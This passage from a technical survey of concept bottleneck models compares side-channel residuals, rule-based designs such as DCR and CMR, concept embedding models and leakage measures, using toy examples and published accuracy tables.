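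On CUB, the plain bottleneck misidentified 19.9% of birds. Adding 16 unnamed dimensions reduced this to 18.3%, and adding 144 reduced it to 17.7%. However, these models had all 112 concepts, so the gain of about two points does not show that unnamed dimensions can replace missing concepts. Another experiment tested this by replacing named concepts with unnamed dimensions while keeping the total at 112. As named concepts were removed, the error of the model with unnamed dimensions changed only slightly, while the plain bottleneck's error rose considerably.

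In the second dataset, BDD-OIA, the task is to predict which of four driving actions are possible in a street scene. It has 21 labelled concepts, such as "traffic light is green", and Sawada and Nakamura added nine unnamed dimensions. They report F1 scores, which fall with both missed and false detections. The average over the four actions rose from 0.610 to 0.658. Most of the improvement came from turning right (0.431 to 0.525) and left (0.483 to 0.551), while the score for "forward" barely changed. The average score for the named concepts also rose, from 0.292 to 0.342.

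Heat maps of the unnamed dimensions suggest that each one mixes several things a person would name separately. One dimension responded to a traffic sign, the signals and the cars in front.

The changing weights can also carry information outside the named concepts, which is a less obvious problem. In the toy task, suppose "striped" is 0.9 for both a zebra and a garter snake. If the weight of "striped" for the answer "zebra" is 5 on the zebra photograph and −5 on the snake photograph, the scores are 4.5 and −4.5. The model distinguishes the two animals without using any unnamed dimension, because the weights carry the information about scales. Debot and Marra therefore count the weights as part of the side channel. A user can see that stripes counted for "zebra" in one photograph and against it in the other, but not why.

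### A residual fitted to what the concepts miss

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, begin with a network that someone has already trained and add the concepts afterwards. Their method has four steps:

1. For each concept, collect images that show it and images that don't (50 pairs in their experiments), and find the direction that best separates the two groups in the network's embedding, its internal description of an image. These images can come from a different dataset.
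2. Measure how far a new image's embedding extends along each concept direction. These measurements are the concept values.
3. Train a sparse linear predictor g, which has few large weights, to predict the label from the concept values.
4. Freeze g and train a second linear predictor r on the full embedding, so that the sum g + r predicts the label as well as possible.

The second predictor, r, is the residual. To pick out the zebra in the toy task, g might add 2 points for striped animals and subtract 2 for unstriped ones. If r adds 3 points for animals without scales and subtracts 3 for scaly ones, the zebra scores 5, the bear 1, the garter snake −1 and the crocodile −5. Without r, the zebra and garter snake tie at 2. A user can remove r at any time to see what the concepts alone predict.

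| Dataset and measure | Original model | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| CUB, accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions), AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions), AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The largest gap was on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, where the residual recovered about 88% of the lost accuracy. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced the 170 original concepts with 527 text descriptions, accuracy on CIFAR-100 also rose, to 0.600 for the concept-only model and 0.691 for the hybrid.

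These recoveries are weak evidence about the concepts, because g and r are both linear functions of the same embedding. Their sum is also linear, and r can supply whatever g lacks. With enough data and no restriction on r, training should arrive at the best linear classifier on the embedding regardless of which concepts g uses. On CIFAR-100 the "original model" is itself a linear classifier on that embedding, so the hybrid should come close to it by construction. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* showed that random directions do almost as well as learned concepts even without a residual, and adding one should in principle remove any loss of accuracy from using meaningless concepts.

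Knowing how often the residual changes the answer is therefore more useful. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that it changed the prediction only when the concept-only prediction was wrong, and did not change confident predictions. The residual is meant for cases where the concepts are insufficient, but they warn that it may dominate in those cases.

Adding a residual does not seem to make corrections more effective. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) rebuilt the design for several datasets on which simple post-hoc models had responded poorly to corrected concepts. The residual improved average performance slightly but did not significantly change how quickly performance rose as users corrected more concepts. This makes sense because r is added to the scores, so correcting a concept changes them by the same amount with or without it.

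*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes another version, which joins the concept values and the full embedding into one list and feeds it to a single linear layer. If all the weights of that layer are trained together, it can solve the task from the embedding and give the concepts almost no weight, whereas a frozen g at least keeps a usable concept-only predictor.

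*Concepts from Representations* (2026) doesn't use a separate residual. It approximates each image's embedding as a combination of a few concept vectors, and a linear layer predicts the label from this approximation. Anything in the embedding that the chosen concepts can't reproduce is lost. To limit the loss, the method extracts its concepts from the trained network rather than relying on a fixed list of concept labels, and it uses multimodal language models to describe them.

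### Yes/no dimensions that the model can average out

Havasi and colleagues restrict the side channel to unnamed yes/no dimensions, which they also use to estimate completeness. Their training maximises

log p(c|x) + log (average of p(y|c,z) over values of z drawn from p(z|x)).

The label predictor receives the true concept labels c during training, so the task loss can't push extra information into the named concepts as it does in ordinary joint training. Anything else the task needs has to go through z. Sampling z means drawing a yes or a no, an abrupt step that the usual gradient can't pass through. Havasi and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, which draws several values of z and makes those that gave the right label a high probability more likely to be drawn again.

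Havasi and colleagues used 20 unnamed dimensions for the hospital warning scores and 100 for CUB, because larger numbers brought no significant improvement. They then trained models on growing subsets of the concepts. With the side channel, yes/no bottlenecks matched the accuracy of leaky, jointly trained models that had the same concepts. When they averaged out the unnamed dimensions by predicting them from the concepts, accuracy returned to that of a model without a side channel. A builder can therefore train one model and decide for each use whether it draws on the unnamed dimensions.

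The same work also addresses the accuracy lost because most concept encoders predict each concept separately. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and an encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. Predicting them separately puts a 25% probability on the animal having both and 25% on it having neither. An autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts in order, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. After predicting fur, it can give scales a very low probability.

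On CUB, this encoder improved label accuracy by about two points and raised the share of images with every concept right from 68.0% to 81.4%. A jointly trained model that passed on probabilities identified 82.7% of the birds but got every concept right in 47.9% of images. On the hospital data, the autoregressive encoder improved label accuracy from 46.6% to 48.5%.

Corrections take more computation in this design because the concepts depend on each other. The model draws many combinations of concept values with the user's correction held fixed, and weights each one by how likely the corrected value was, given the concepts that came before it. Suppose the encoder predicts fur first, with a probability of 0.5, and then gives scales a probability of 0.02 if there is fur and 0.98 if there isn't. If the user confirms that the animal has scales, the combinations with fur receive a weight of 0.02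 and the others 0.98. The probability of fur falls to 0.02, so correcting scales also corrects fur.

Based on the reported times per pass through the CUB data, the autoregressive model with a side channel took nearly five hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with roughly two for a plain yes/no bottleneck.

### Side channels that determine a rule

Two designs use the extra information to determine a logic rule, which the model then applies to the named concepts. This makes the calculation that produces the answer fully readable.

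Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which generates a new rule for every input. It starts from concept embeddings, so each concept has a vector as well as a truth value between 0 and 1. For each class, one small network reads a concept's vector and outputs the concept's role, which is 1 if the concept should be true and 0 if it should be false. Another outputs its relevance, which is 0 if the rule should ignore the concept. The model then computes

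match = min( max(1 − role, value), max(1 − value, role) )

for each concept, and the truth of the rule is the smallest value of max(1 − relevance, match) over all concepts. A rule is thus only as true as its worst-matching relevant concept.

In the toy task, suppose "striped" has a value of 0.9 and a relevance of 1. For a photograph of a zebra, the networks can output a role of 1, which gives the rule "zebra if striped" and a truth of 0.9. For a photograph of a garter snake, they can output a role of 0, which gives "zebra if not striped" and a truth of 0.1. This lets the model classify every animal correctly if the vector for "striped" also contains information about scales. A user can check each rule against the picture but will not learn why the rule changed.

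To describe the model as a whole, Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules it produced for the training examples of each class and join them with "or". This recovers the right rules on simple datasets where they are known, such as adding two handwritten digits. But in the toy task, it would give "striped" as the rule for both zebra and garter snake. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that these global rules may not match the model's exact reasoning.

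In the 2023 experiments, DCR improved AUC by up to about 25% over readable models that use truth values alone, and the gains were largest on datasets that lack concepts by design. On the digit task it reached 97.4% accuracy, within the 97.2% to 98.0% range of systems that had the correct rules from the start. *CLMN* (2025), which adapts the two networks to text, is more cautious and argues that a classifier using only the rules would perform badly because it doesn't make full use of the feature vectors.

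*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) replaced the freshly generated rules with a fixed rulebook that a person can inspect before using the model. In its Concept Memory Reasoner (CMR), each rule marks every concept as required, forbidden or irrelevant. A neural network called the selector picks a rule based on the input, and the model applies that rule to the predicted concepts. The model learns the rules and the selector together.

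The selector can determine the answer on its own even when the rules are readable. Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough to allow this: one that is always true, one that requires every concept and one that forbids every concept. Whichever concepts are present, the first rule gives "yes" and at least one of the other two gives "no". The selector can therefore produce either answer by choosing a rule, so the model can match an ordinary network with any list of concepts.

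To discourage this, training favours rules that resemble the concepts present in the examples they classify as "yes". Each concept scores 1 if it agrees with the rule, 0.5 if the rule ignores it and 0 if it contradicts the rule. For a zebra, "zebra if striped" scores 1, while a rule that always gives "zebra" scores 0.5. Training doesn't reward this resemblance for "no" answers, so the selector can still reject a garter snake by picking "zebra if not striped".

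The table shows their accuracy on CelebA, where the models had to get three attributes right at once, and on the digit task. "Two digits unnamed" means the concept list left out the digits 0 and 1.

| Model | CelebA | Digits, all named | Digits, two unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four plain bottlenecks | 50.4% | 97.4% | 77.6% |
| DCR | 35.7% | 90.7% | 92.2% |
| CMR | 63.2% | 97.3% | 94.7% |
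| Concept embedding model | 65.4% | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Network without concepts | 65.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

CMR recovered about 86% of the gap on CelebA. The network without concepts is a poor baseline for the digit task because its accuracy varied widely between runs. DCR did worse than a plain bottleneck on CelebA, and on CUB its AUC was exactly 0.5, no better than guessing. This is hard to reconcile with its strong results a year earlier, especially because several researchers worked on both designs. DCR may depend heavily on the task and the training setup.

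A fixed rulebook also allows guarantees that the other designs can't offer. In one CelebA rulebook, every rule for "wavy hair" that could be satisfied also required "not bald". The model therefore can't predict wavy hair when it also predicts "bald", whichever rule the selector picks. The guarantee covers only the predicted concepts, so it doesn't help if the encoder fails to detect that someone is bald. Experts can also add rules during training. When Debot and colleagues made a rulebook too small to hold all the correct rules for adding digits, adding some by hand led the model to correct the others in every run.

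In 2025, Debot and Marra found that CMR could not add digits accurately when it had to apply its whole rulebook without the selector, even though the concepts were complete. Supplying rules from a decision tree solved this, so the problem was how CMR learns its rules, not the use of rules.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Side channel | How it joins the concepts | Training order | What a user can read |
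|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid CBM, Mahinpei and colleagues | Unnamed neurons | One network uses both | Everything together | Concept values |
| Unsupervised concepts, Sawada and Nakamura | Unnamed dimensions and changing weights | Weighted sum | Everything together | Concept values and their weights for one image |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM, Yuksekgonul and colleagues | Scores from a second predictor | Addition | Concept part first, then frozen | Concept values, fixed weights and the residual's share of each score |
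| Latent side channel, Havasi and colleagues | Unnamed yes/no dimensions | One network uses both | Together, with true concepts as input to the label predictor | Concept values, and predictions with the channel averaged out |
| DCR, Barbiero and colleagues | Roles and relevances | Determines a rule for each input | Concept vectors first in most experiments | The rule for one input |
| CMR, Debot and colleagues | Choice of a rule | Picks a rule from a fixed list | Together, with true concepts as input to the rules | The whole rulebook and the chosen rule |

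The accuracies of these designs are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different datasets, starting networks and lists of concepts.

### Choosing a residual

A small residual is a sensible starting point. It saves computation and leaves fewer dimensions to inspect. Sawada and Nakamura got most of their gain on CUB with sixteen dimensions, and Havasi and colleagues stopped adding dimensions when more no longer helped. But limiting the size doesn't force the label predictor to use the concepts, because even a small residual can determine the label by itself. In the toy task, two yes/no dimensions or a single unrestricted number are enough to identify every animal.

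A residual can also hide that the label predictor is too simple. A linear predictor can't compute an exclusive or of the named concepts, for example, but Debot and Marra point out that the side channel can supply it instead. The model then depends on unnamed dimensions for something that a more expressive predictor could have computed from the named concepts.

The order of training affects what the concept part learns. Training it first and freezing it, as in the hybrid post-hoc model, produces a predictor that works without the residual. But its weights can be misleading when a named concept is correlated with a missing one. If most striped animals in the training data were garter snakes, the concept part would learn to predict "garter snake" from stripes, and the residual would have to correct that prediction for every zebra. Training both parts together can avoid this mistake, but it also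 allows the model to predict without using the concepts unless an added penalty discourages this.

Finally, the builder has to choose between adding the residual's scores to those of the concepts and letting one network combine the two. Addition lets a user see how many points each part contributed, but a sum can't represent every interaction. Suppose the toy task were to say whether an animal has exactly one of the two attributes, stripes or scales. If the residual represented only scales, no sum of separate scores for stripes and scales would be right for all four animals. The residual would have to represent stripes as well and compute the entire answer, which would make the named concept redundant. A network that reads both could solve the task with a residual for scales alone. Addition is probably the better default when the concepts already predict most labels correctly and the residual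 only makes small adjustments, while a joint network suits tasks where the meaning of a named concept depends on something missing from the list.

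## Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept as a vector computed from the image. This adds capacity within the named concepts rather than in a separate channel. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the design in 2022 and claimed it avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Later work supports their claim that, when concepts are missing, a CEM is more accurate than a scalar bottleneck, which represents each concept as a single number. The evidence for several of their other claims is weaker.

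### How the model builds a concept's vector

The model processes an image in five steps:

1. A network turns the image into a latent code h, a list of numbers that all the concepts share.
2. For each concept, two small layers each compute a vector of m numbers from h. The active vector c⁺ represents the concept as present, and the inactive vector c⁻ represents it as absent. Each layer is a matrix multiplication followed by a leaky ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones.
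3. A scoring function combines the two vectors into a probability that the concept is present, p = σ(w · [c⁺, c⁻] + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. All concepts share the same weights w and offset b.
4. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to that probability: c = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻.
5. It joins the k mixed vectors end to end, which gives k × m numbers, and a linear layer turns these into a score for each class.

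Suppose the toy model has the single concept "striped", with m = 2, and receives a badly lit photograph of a zebra. The active vector is (2, 0) and the inactive vector is (0, 1). If the scoring weights are (0.4, 0, 0, −3) and the offset is 0, the score is 0.4 × 2 − 3 × 1 = −2.2, and σ turns this into a probability p of about 0.1. The mixture is 0.1 × (2, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.9). A user who can see the stripes intervenes by setting p to 1, which changes the mixture to (2, 0).

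Suppose the vector for "striped" is usually (2, 0) for zebras, (2, 2) for garter snakes, (0, 1) for bears and (0, 3) for crocodiles. A linear layer can pick the animal whose usual vector is closest. Before the correction, the vector (0.2, 0.9) is closest to the one for bears, so the model wrongly predicts "bear". After the correction, it predicts "zebra", which is correct.

The correction works because the active vector comes from this photograph and already encodes the absence of scales. In the leaky scalar model described earlier, the only corrected value available was 1, which moved a zebra into the range for garter snakes. Having two vectors lets the user correct the prediction for stripes without erasing the other information extracted from the image.

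It also means a vector labelled "striped" contains information about scales. The concept loss constrains only one weighted sum of the 2m numbers in the two vectors, so training on the task loss can make the rest encode anything that helps predict the class. Debot and Marra therefore treat p as the concept's value and both vectors as a side channel. With a linear label predictor, a user can calculate how much the vector for "striped" contributed to each class score, but can't tell whether that contribution came from stripes or from scales.

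### Training with random corrections

Training minimises the same weighted sum of task loss and concept loss as in a jointly trained bottleneck. The concept loss compares each p with the concept's label. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave it a weight of 5 for CUB and 1 for their other tasks.

They also added RandInt, which corrects concepts at random during training. For each example, it has a 0.25 probability of replacing each concept's p with the true label, independently of the other concepts. At test time, the model uses its own probabilities unless a user intervenes.

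RandInt changes which vector the task loss trains. In the zebra example, the mixture multiplies the active vector by 0.1 and the inactive vector by 0.9. The inactive vector therefore receives nine times as much of the task loss's gradient, the signal used to adjust each number during training, even though the animal is striped. When RandInt sets p to 1, the active vector receives all of this gradient and the inactive vector none. The task loss also stops influencing p for that example, but the concept loss still updates both vectors. Over many examples, this trains each vector to support the right answer in the situation where a user would select it.

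Raising RandInt's correction probability slightly lowered accuracy on CUB but made the model respond better to corrections, and the benefit levelled off at around 0.25. Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that RandInt indirectly trains the model to answer correctly when all its concepts are correct. The training is indirect because, at a probability of 0.25, RandInt corrects all the concepts in a six-concept model for only 1 in 4,096 examples.

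RandInt is less useful for scalar bottlenecks. When a concept's value is replaced with a fixed 1 or 0, the task loss can't adjust that concept's representation, whereas in a CEM it can still adjust the selected vector. In the 2022 experiments, RandInt made scalar models respond worse to corrections on CelebA, where concepts were missing, and slightly better on CUB.

### Accuracy in the 2022 experiments

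Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the design on three artificial tasks and two image datasets:

- **XOR:** The input is two random numbers between 0 and 1. The concepts are whether each exceeds 0.5, and the label is whether exactly one does.
- **Trigonometric:** The input is seven values computed from three hidden random numbers. The concepts are whether each hidden number is positive, and the label is whether the first two have a positive sum.
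- **Dot:** The input is the sum and difference of two random arrows in a plane. Each concept records whether one arrow points broadly the same way as a fixed reference arrow, and the label is whether the two random arrows point broadly the same way as each other.
- **CUB:** The model has all 112 concepts and must identify 200 species.
- **CelebA:** The model has six concepts and must choose among 256 classes, which depend on two further attributes.

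The vectors had 128 numbers for the artificial tasks and 16 for the images. Each hybrid CBM's bottleneck had the same total size as the corresponding CEM's. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Task | No concepts | Scalar, yes/no | Scalar, probabilities | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Trigonometric | 98.5% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
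| Dot | 97.6% | 48.0% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| CUB | 73.4% | 67.1% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| CelebA | 26.8% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |

The most striking result is on Dot, where Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report a lead over scalar bottlenecks of up to 45 points, although their table shows 49. Much of this gap comes from the label predictor, which was a single linear layer in every model. Two arrows point broadly the same way 75% of the time if they fall on the same side of the line perpendicular to the reference direction, and 25% of the time if they fall on opposite sides. Given the correct values of both concepts, a predictor can therefore reach 75% accuracy, but only if it can compute an exclusive or, which a linear layer can't. Roughly 27 of the 49 points come from this limitation, and the other 22 from information that the concepts lack.

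On XOR, the concepts are complete, so the gap is entirely due to the linear layer. The CEM succeeds with a linear layer because each concept's vector can also encode the other concept.

The Trigonometric task shows how much information a single number can carry. When the first two hidden numbers have the same sign, the signs determine the answer. When the signs differ, which happens half the time, they predict the answer no better than chance. Yes/no concepts therefore allow at most 75% accuracy, and the yes/no bottleneck came close to that. The version that passes on probabilities reached 98.4%, as high as the CEM, presumably because its probabilities also encoded the sizes of the hidden numbers.

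The image results are closer. On CUB, the CEM's 6.4-point lead over the hybrid CBM is uncertain, because the hybrid's 95% confidence interval runs from 64.3% to 77.7%. With only 28 concepts, the hybrid reached 77.2% and the CEM 76.8%. Removing concepts should not improve a model, so the hybrid's 70.7% with all 112 is probably due to some poor training runs. The network without concepts is also a fairly weak baseline on CUB, well below the 82.5% of Koh and colleagues' standard network, although theirs started from a different pretrained network.

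Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the CEM beat the network without concepts by 5 points on CelebA, but the difference in their table is 3.8. They take this as a sign that concept labels can raise accuracy rather than lower it. This may be true of their reduced version of CelebA, where training images were scarce and the labels provided extra guidance. But the hybrid CBM improved by nearly as much, so the result is not specific to vectors. On the CelebA task used to test CMR in 2024, a CEM and a network without concepts were practically equal.

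### The Concept Alignment Score

Concept accuracy measures whether p is right, but not whether the whole vector represents the concept. To measure this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the Concept Alignment Score (CAS). It groups test examples with similar representations of a concept and checks whether the examples in each group have the same label for it.

For one concept and one number of groups, the score is

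homogeneity = 1 − H(C|Π) / H(C).

H(C) is the uncertainty about the concept's label, and H(C|Π) is the uncertainty that remains once the group is known. Suppose four of eight photographs show striped animals. If one group has three striped animals and one unstriped, and the other has one striped and three unstriped, then H(C) is 1 bit and H(C|Π) is 0.81 bits. The homogeneity is therefore 0.19, while perfectly sorted groups would score 1. CAS averages homogeneity over all concepts and over different numbers of groups, from 2 up to the number of test examples in steps of 50.

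| Task | No concepts | Scalar, probabilities | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 79.7% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Trigonometric | 63.0% | 97.8% | 73.8% | 97.6% |
| Dot | 57.3% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 96.0% |
| CUB | 82.1% | 80.8% | 83.2% | 86.1% |
| CelebA | 71.7% | 75.6% | 77.5% | 79.5% |

The CEM scored higher than the hybrid on all five tasks, by 23 or 24 points on Trigonometric and Dot but by no more than 3 on the others. However, the comparison puts the hybrid at a disadvantage, because its representation of a concept included every unnamed dimension as well as the concept's own value. On CUB, that is 1,680 unnamed numbers and one named one, so the grouping would depend mostly on dimensions that nobody intended to represent that concept. Someone using a hybrid CBM would read only the named value, and average concept accuracy was similar across all these models.

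CAS also can't detect extra information in a concept's representation. A high score shows only that the concept is easy to recover. In the leaky scalar example, "striped" had values of 0.95, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.05 for the four animals. Splitting these values into two groups would separate striped from unstriped animals perfectly, and splitting them into four would put each kind of animal in its own group. The score is 1 in both cases, even though the value also reveals whether the animal has scales.

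The scale is also misleading, because when there are as many groups as examples, every group is perfectly uniform, whatever the representation. This raises the scores of all models and helps explain why even networks without concepts scored between 57% and 82%. On CUB, such a network scored higher than the scalar bottlenecks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this is because some bird concepts belong to only a few species, so grouping birds by species also groups them by concept. The majority-vote labels strengthen this effect.

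### The information-plane argument

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used the information plane to propose an explanation for the CEM's accuracy. The information plane is a graph of how much information a layer contains about the input, I(X;Ĉ), and about the label, I(Ĉ;Y), as training proceeds. They expected scalar bottlenecks to discard information about the input because they are so narrow, and to lose accuracy as a result. They expected vectors to have room to keep that information.

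The graphs matched this prediction. The estimated information about the input rose throughout training for the CEM and the hybrid CBM, but tended to fall after a while for scalar bottlenecks. However, it also fell for the network without concepts, which was as accurate as the CEM on all three artificial tasks. Losing information about the input therefore can't by itself explain low accuracy.

The method is also doubtful. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed the research that used it and explained why the first quantity is hard to interpret. If the input varies continuously and the network contains no randomness, the information that a layer has about the input is infinite for many common activation functions, including the leaky ReLU in CEMs. If the input is instead treated as a finite list of examples, the information is the logarithm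 of the number of examples, as long as the layer gives each one a different output. For 600 test examples, that is about 9.2 bits throughout training. The true value cannot rise or fall as the graphs show in either case. Yes/no bottlenecks are an exception because they have finitely many possible outputs.

The estimate is what changes during training. One common estimator sorts a layer's outputs into bins and treats outputs in the same bin as identical. For the four leaky "striped" values, bins half a unit wide group 0.95 with 0.65 and 0.35 with 0.05, so the estimate is 1 bit. Bins a quarter of a unit wide separate all four values, so the estimate is 2 bits. The estimate also rises if the bins stay fixed and the values move apart.

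Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used random noise instead of bins, but as Geiger explains, the amount of noise plays much the same role as the width of a bin. They acknowledged that the estimate depends on the noise and the number of dimensions, and made the noise variance proportional to that number to compensate. This doesn't remove the geometric problem, because the numbers in a concept's vector can keep growing, unlike probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1. The curve may therefore rise because the vectors for different images moved further apart, even if they gained no information.

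Geiger also found that the evidence against a causal link between compression and good performance on new data was stronger than the evidence for one. In the theory behind the information plane, compression should help, so the 2022 argument reverses its usual role. A simpler explanation for the CEM's accuracy is that its vectors give the label predictor useful information that the concept labels lack, in a form that a linear layer can use. The accuracy results support this explanation without any estimate of mutual information.

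### Probabilistic concept embeddings

In 2023, Kim and colleagues introduced the probabilistic concept bottleneck model (ProbCBM), which represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. The distribution has a mean and a variance for each dimension. Higher variance indicates more uncertainty about the concept, and the model uses this uncertainty when it predicts the class. According to *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), uncertainty on CUB and on a dataset of animal photographs rose when the relevant part of the image was hidden, and it was higher where predictions were less accurate. The uncertainty also helped in choosing which concepts a person should correct.

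These uncertainty values may not be reliable for individual images. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) compares ProbCBM with a rival method on randomly chosen photographs and finds that ProbCBM often gave low uncertainty to concepts that were visibly unclear. The comparison measures a concept's uncertainty by multiplying its variances, one for each dimension, and then rescales the results to between 0 and 1. The multiplication could explain part of the finding. With 16 dimensions, halving every variance makes the product 65,536 times smaller, so if the rescaling is linear, a moderately uncertain concept would look almost certain.

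ProbCBM also handles corrections differently from a CEM. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) explains that a correction in ProbCBM replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned vector that stands for "present" or "absent". In the toy task, correcting "striped" would thus give a zebra and a garter snake the same vector, losing the information about scales.

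*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) combines the two approaches in MixCEM. For images like those in training, a correction can preserve information from the image, as in a CEM. For unfamiliar images, where that information may be unreliable, a correction makes the same change every time. To do this, MixCEM multiplies the image-specific part by 1 − H(p), where p is the concept's predicted probability and H(p) is the uncertainty about the concept. The factor is about 0.53 when p is 0.1 and falls to 0 when p is 0.5.

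### Later comparisons

Skirzyński and colleagues tested these designs on artificial images of two types of robot, which the models had to tell apart by features such as the shape of their feet. The researchers controlled which concepts determined the label. One set of concepts contained everything the labelling rule used. Another replaced "pointy feet" with six specific foot types that appeared in the training images. Four more types appeared only in the test images, so no foot concept applied to 40% of the test robots. For three further sets, pretrained models supplied the concept labels or chose the concepts. The table shows accuracy without corrections, averaged over ten runs.

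| Concepts | Scalar CBM | CEM | ProbCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the labelling rule | 84.5% | 84.2% | 86.8% |
| Specific foot types, some missing | 77.6% | 85.8% | 86.1% |
| The same, labelled by a vision-language model | 71.9% | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| Single words ranked by a vision-language model | 74.2% | 83.8% | 84.9% |

These results support the 2022 claim about missing concepts. With some foot types missing, the CEM was about eight points more accurate than the scalar bottleneck, but less accurate than an ordinary network without concepts, which reached 88%. The CEM's vectors encoded the shape of unfamiliar feet, but in a form the label predictor could not use. With the full set of concepts, the CEM had no advantage over the scalar model, and it was less accurate once a user had corrected every concept, at 89.2% against 92.0%.

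The CEM's accuracy stayed between 83.8% and 85.8% on all five sets, while the scalar model's varied by more than 12 points. This stability is useful to someone building a model with poor concepts, but it also means that a CEM's accuracy is almost no help in judging whether its concepts are good.

A second benchmark tested whether models could recognize valid Sudoku boards. The concepts were the 27 rules for rows, columns and blocks, which fully determine whether a board is valid. Each model could pass uncertain boards to a person, but had to classify 99% of the rest correctly. With clear images, the scalar CBM classified 80% of boards itself and the CEM 73%, a difference well within the variation between runs. With blurry images, they classified 59% and 36%. An ordinary network classified fewer than 5% in both cases. The concepts were therefore very useful for this task, but there was no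 benefit from turning them into vectors.

Skirzyński and colleagues designed these benchmarks to diagnose models rather than rank them, and real images are messier. Still, the results suggest that vectors help mainly when the concept list is incomplete or badly labelled.

### Vector length and the choice of a shared residual

The vector length m affects the size of two parts of the model. The layers that produce the vectors have 2k(nm + m) parameters, where k is the number of concepts and n is the length of the latent code, and the linear label predictor has about km parameters per class. In the 2022 model for CUB, with k = 112 and m = n = 16, the vector layers have 60,928 parameters and the label predictor has 358,600, while a linear predictor on 112 scalar concepts has 22,600. The difference is small compared with the roughly 21 million parameters of the image network, and each pass through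 the training data took less than 10% longer.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found little benefit from vectors longer than 8 to 16 numbers, and performance was noticeably worse only with about four numbers or fewer. They made the latent code as long as each vector, so all 1,792 numbers in the CUB bottleneck came from a code of 16. The vectors for different concepts are therefore far from independent, and the bottleneck can hold much less separate information than its size suggests.

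CEMs, which use concept vectors, were about as accurate as hybrid CBMs, which use a shared residual, on CelebA and on CUB with 28 concepts, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer them. A better reason is that correcting concepts helped CEMs in 2022 experiments but did little for hybrids of the same size. Espinosa Zarlenga has since shown that small hybrids, and large ones with an extra training term, also respond well to corrections, so this advantage depends partly on how the hybrid is trained.

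The choice also depends on what the concept list lacks. Vectors suit information that refines a named concept, such as the exact shade of a wing that the list only calls "brown", because the extra detail is stored where a user would expect it. If the missing information is unrelated to the named concepts, such as scales when the list only includes stripes, a CEM has to store it under a misleading name. A shared residual at least shows that something unnamed contributed to the answer. It can also be much smaller, because its size doesn't have to grow with the number of concepts.

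## What a concept's vector carries besides the concept

A yes/no label contains at most one bit of information, but the vector that represents it in a concept embedding model can contain much more. The extra information helps the model when the concept list is incomplete, and it remains after a user corrects the concept. It can also mislead the model when an image differs from those in training. The remedies all limit this extra information but differ in how much they remove and when.

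### Why a correction leaves the surplus in place

Eight yes/no values are enough to distinguish 200 bird species. Each concept's vector in the 2022 bird model has 16 numbers, so a single vector has room to encode the species.

The way the model computes its vectors makes this a practical possibility. The latent code behind all the vectors also has 16 numbers, and the two steps that turn it into a vector are reversible unless the matrix is singular. Anyone who knew the weights could therefore usually reconstruct the entire code from one active vector. The vector for "white wings" would then contain everything the model has extracted from the photograph, including its evidence about the beak and the tail.

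Correcting a concept doesn't remove this extra information, because both vectors come from the image and the user only chooses between them. After the user corrects "striped" on every toy photograph, a scalar contains one bit about the class, while the vector still contains two.

The surplus can also include information about the corrected concept itself. The model computes the probability of stripes from both vectors, so at least one of them has to change with the stripes. With the scoring weights used earlier, a badly lit zebra with an inactive vector of (0, 1) got a probability of 0.1. If a clear photograph of a zebra has the same active vector but an inactive vector of (0, 0), the probability is about 0.69. A user who sets "striped" to 0 for the clear photograph therefore selects a vector that still contains evidence of stripes. The label predictor could learn to use that evidence and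 ignore the user's choice. Random corrections during training do little to prevent this because they always use the true label, so they never include a striped animal deliberately marked as unstriped.

Evidence about one concept can also remain in the vectors of other concepts. A user who corrects a bird's wing colour by changing one concept replaces 16 of the 1,792 numbers that the label predictor receives. The other 1,776 still come from the latent code that led to the mistake.

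### Two leakage scores

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) proposed two scores to separate these kinds of surplus. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more the learned concepts reveal about the task label than the true concept labels do. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more the learned concepts reveal about each other than the true concept labels do.

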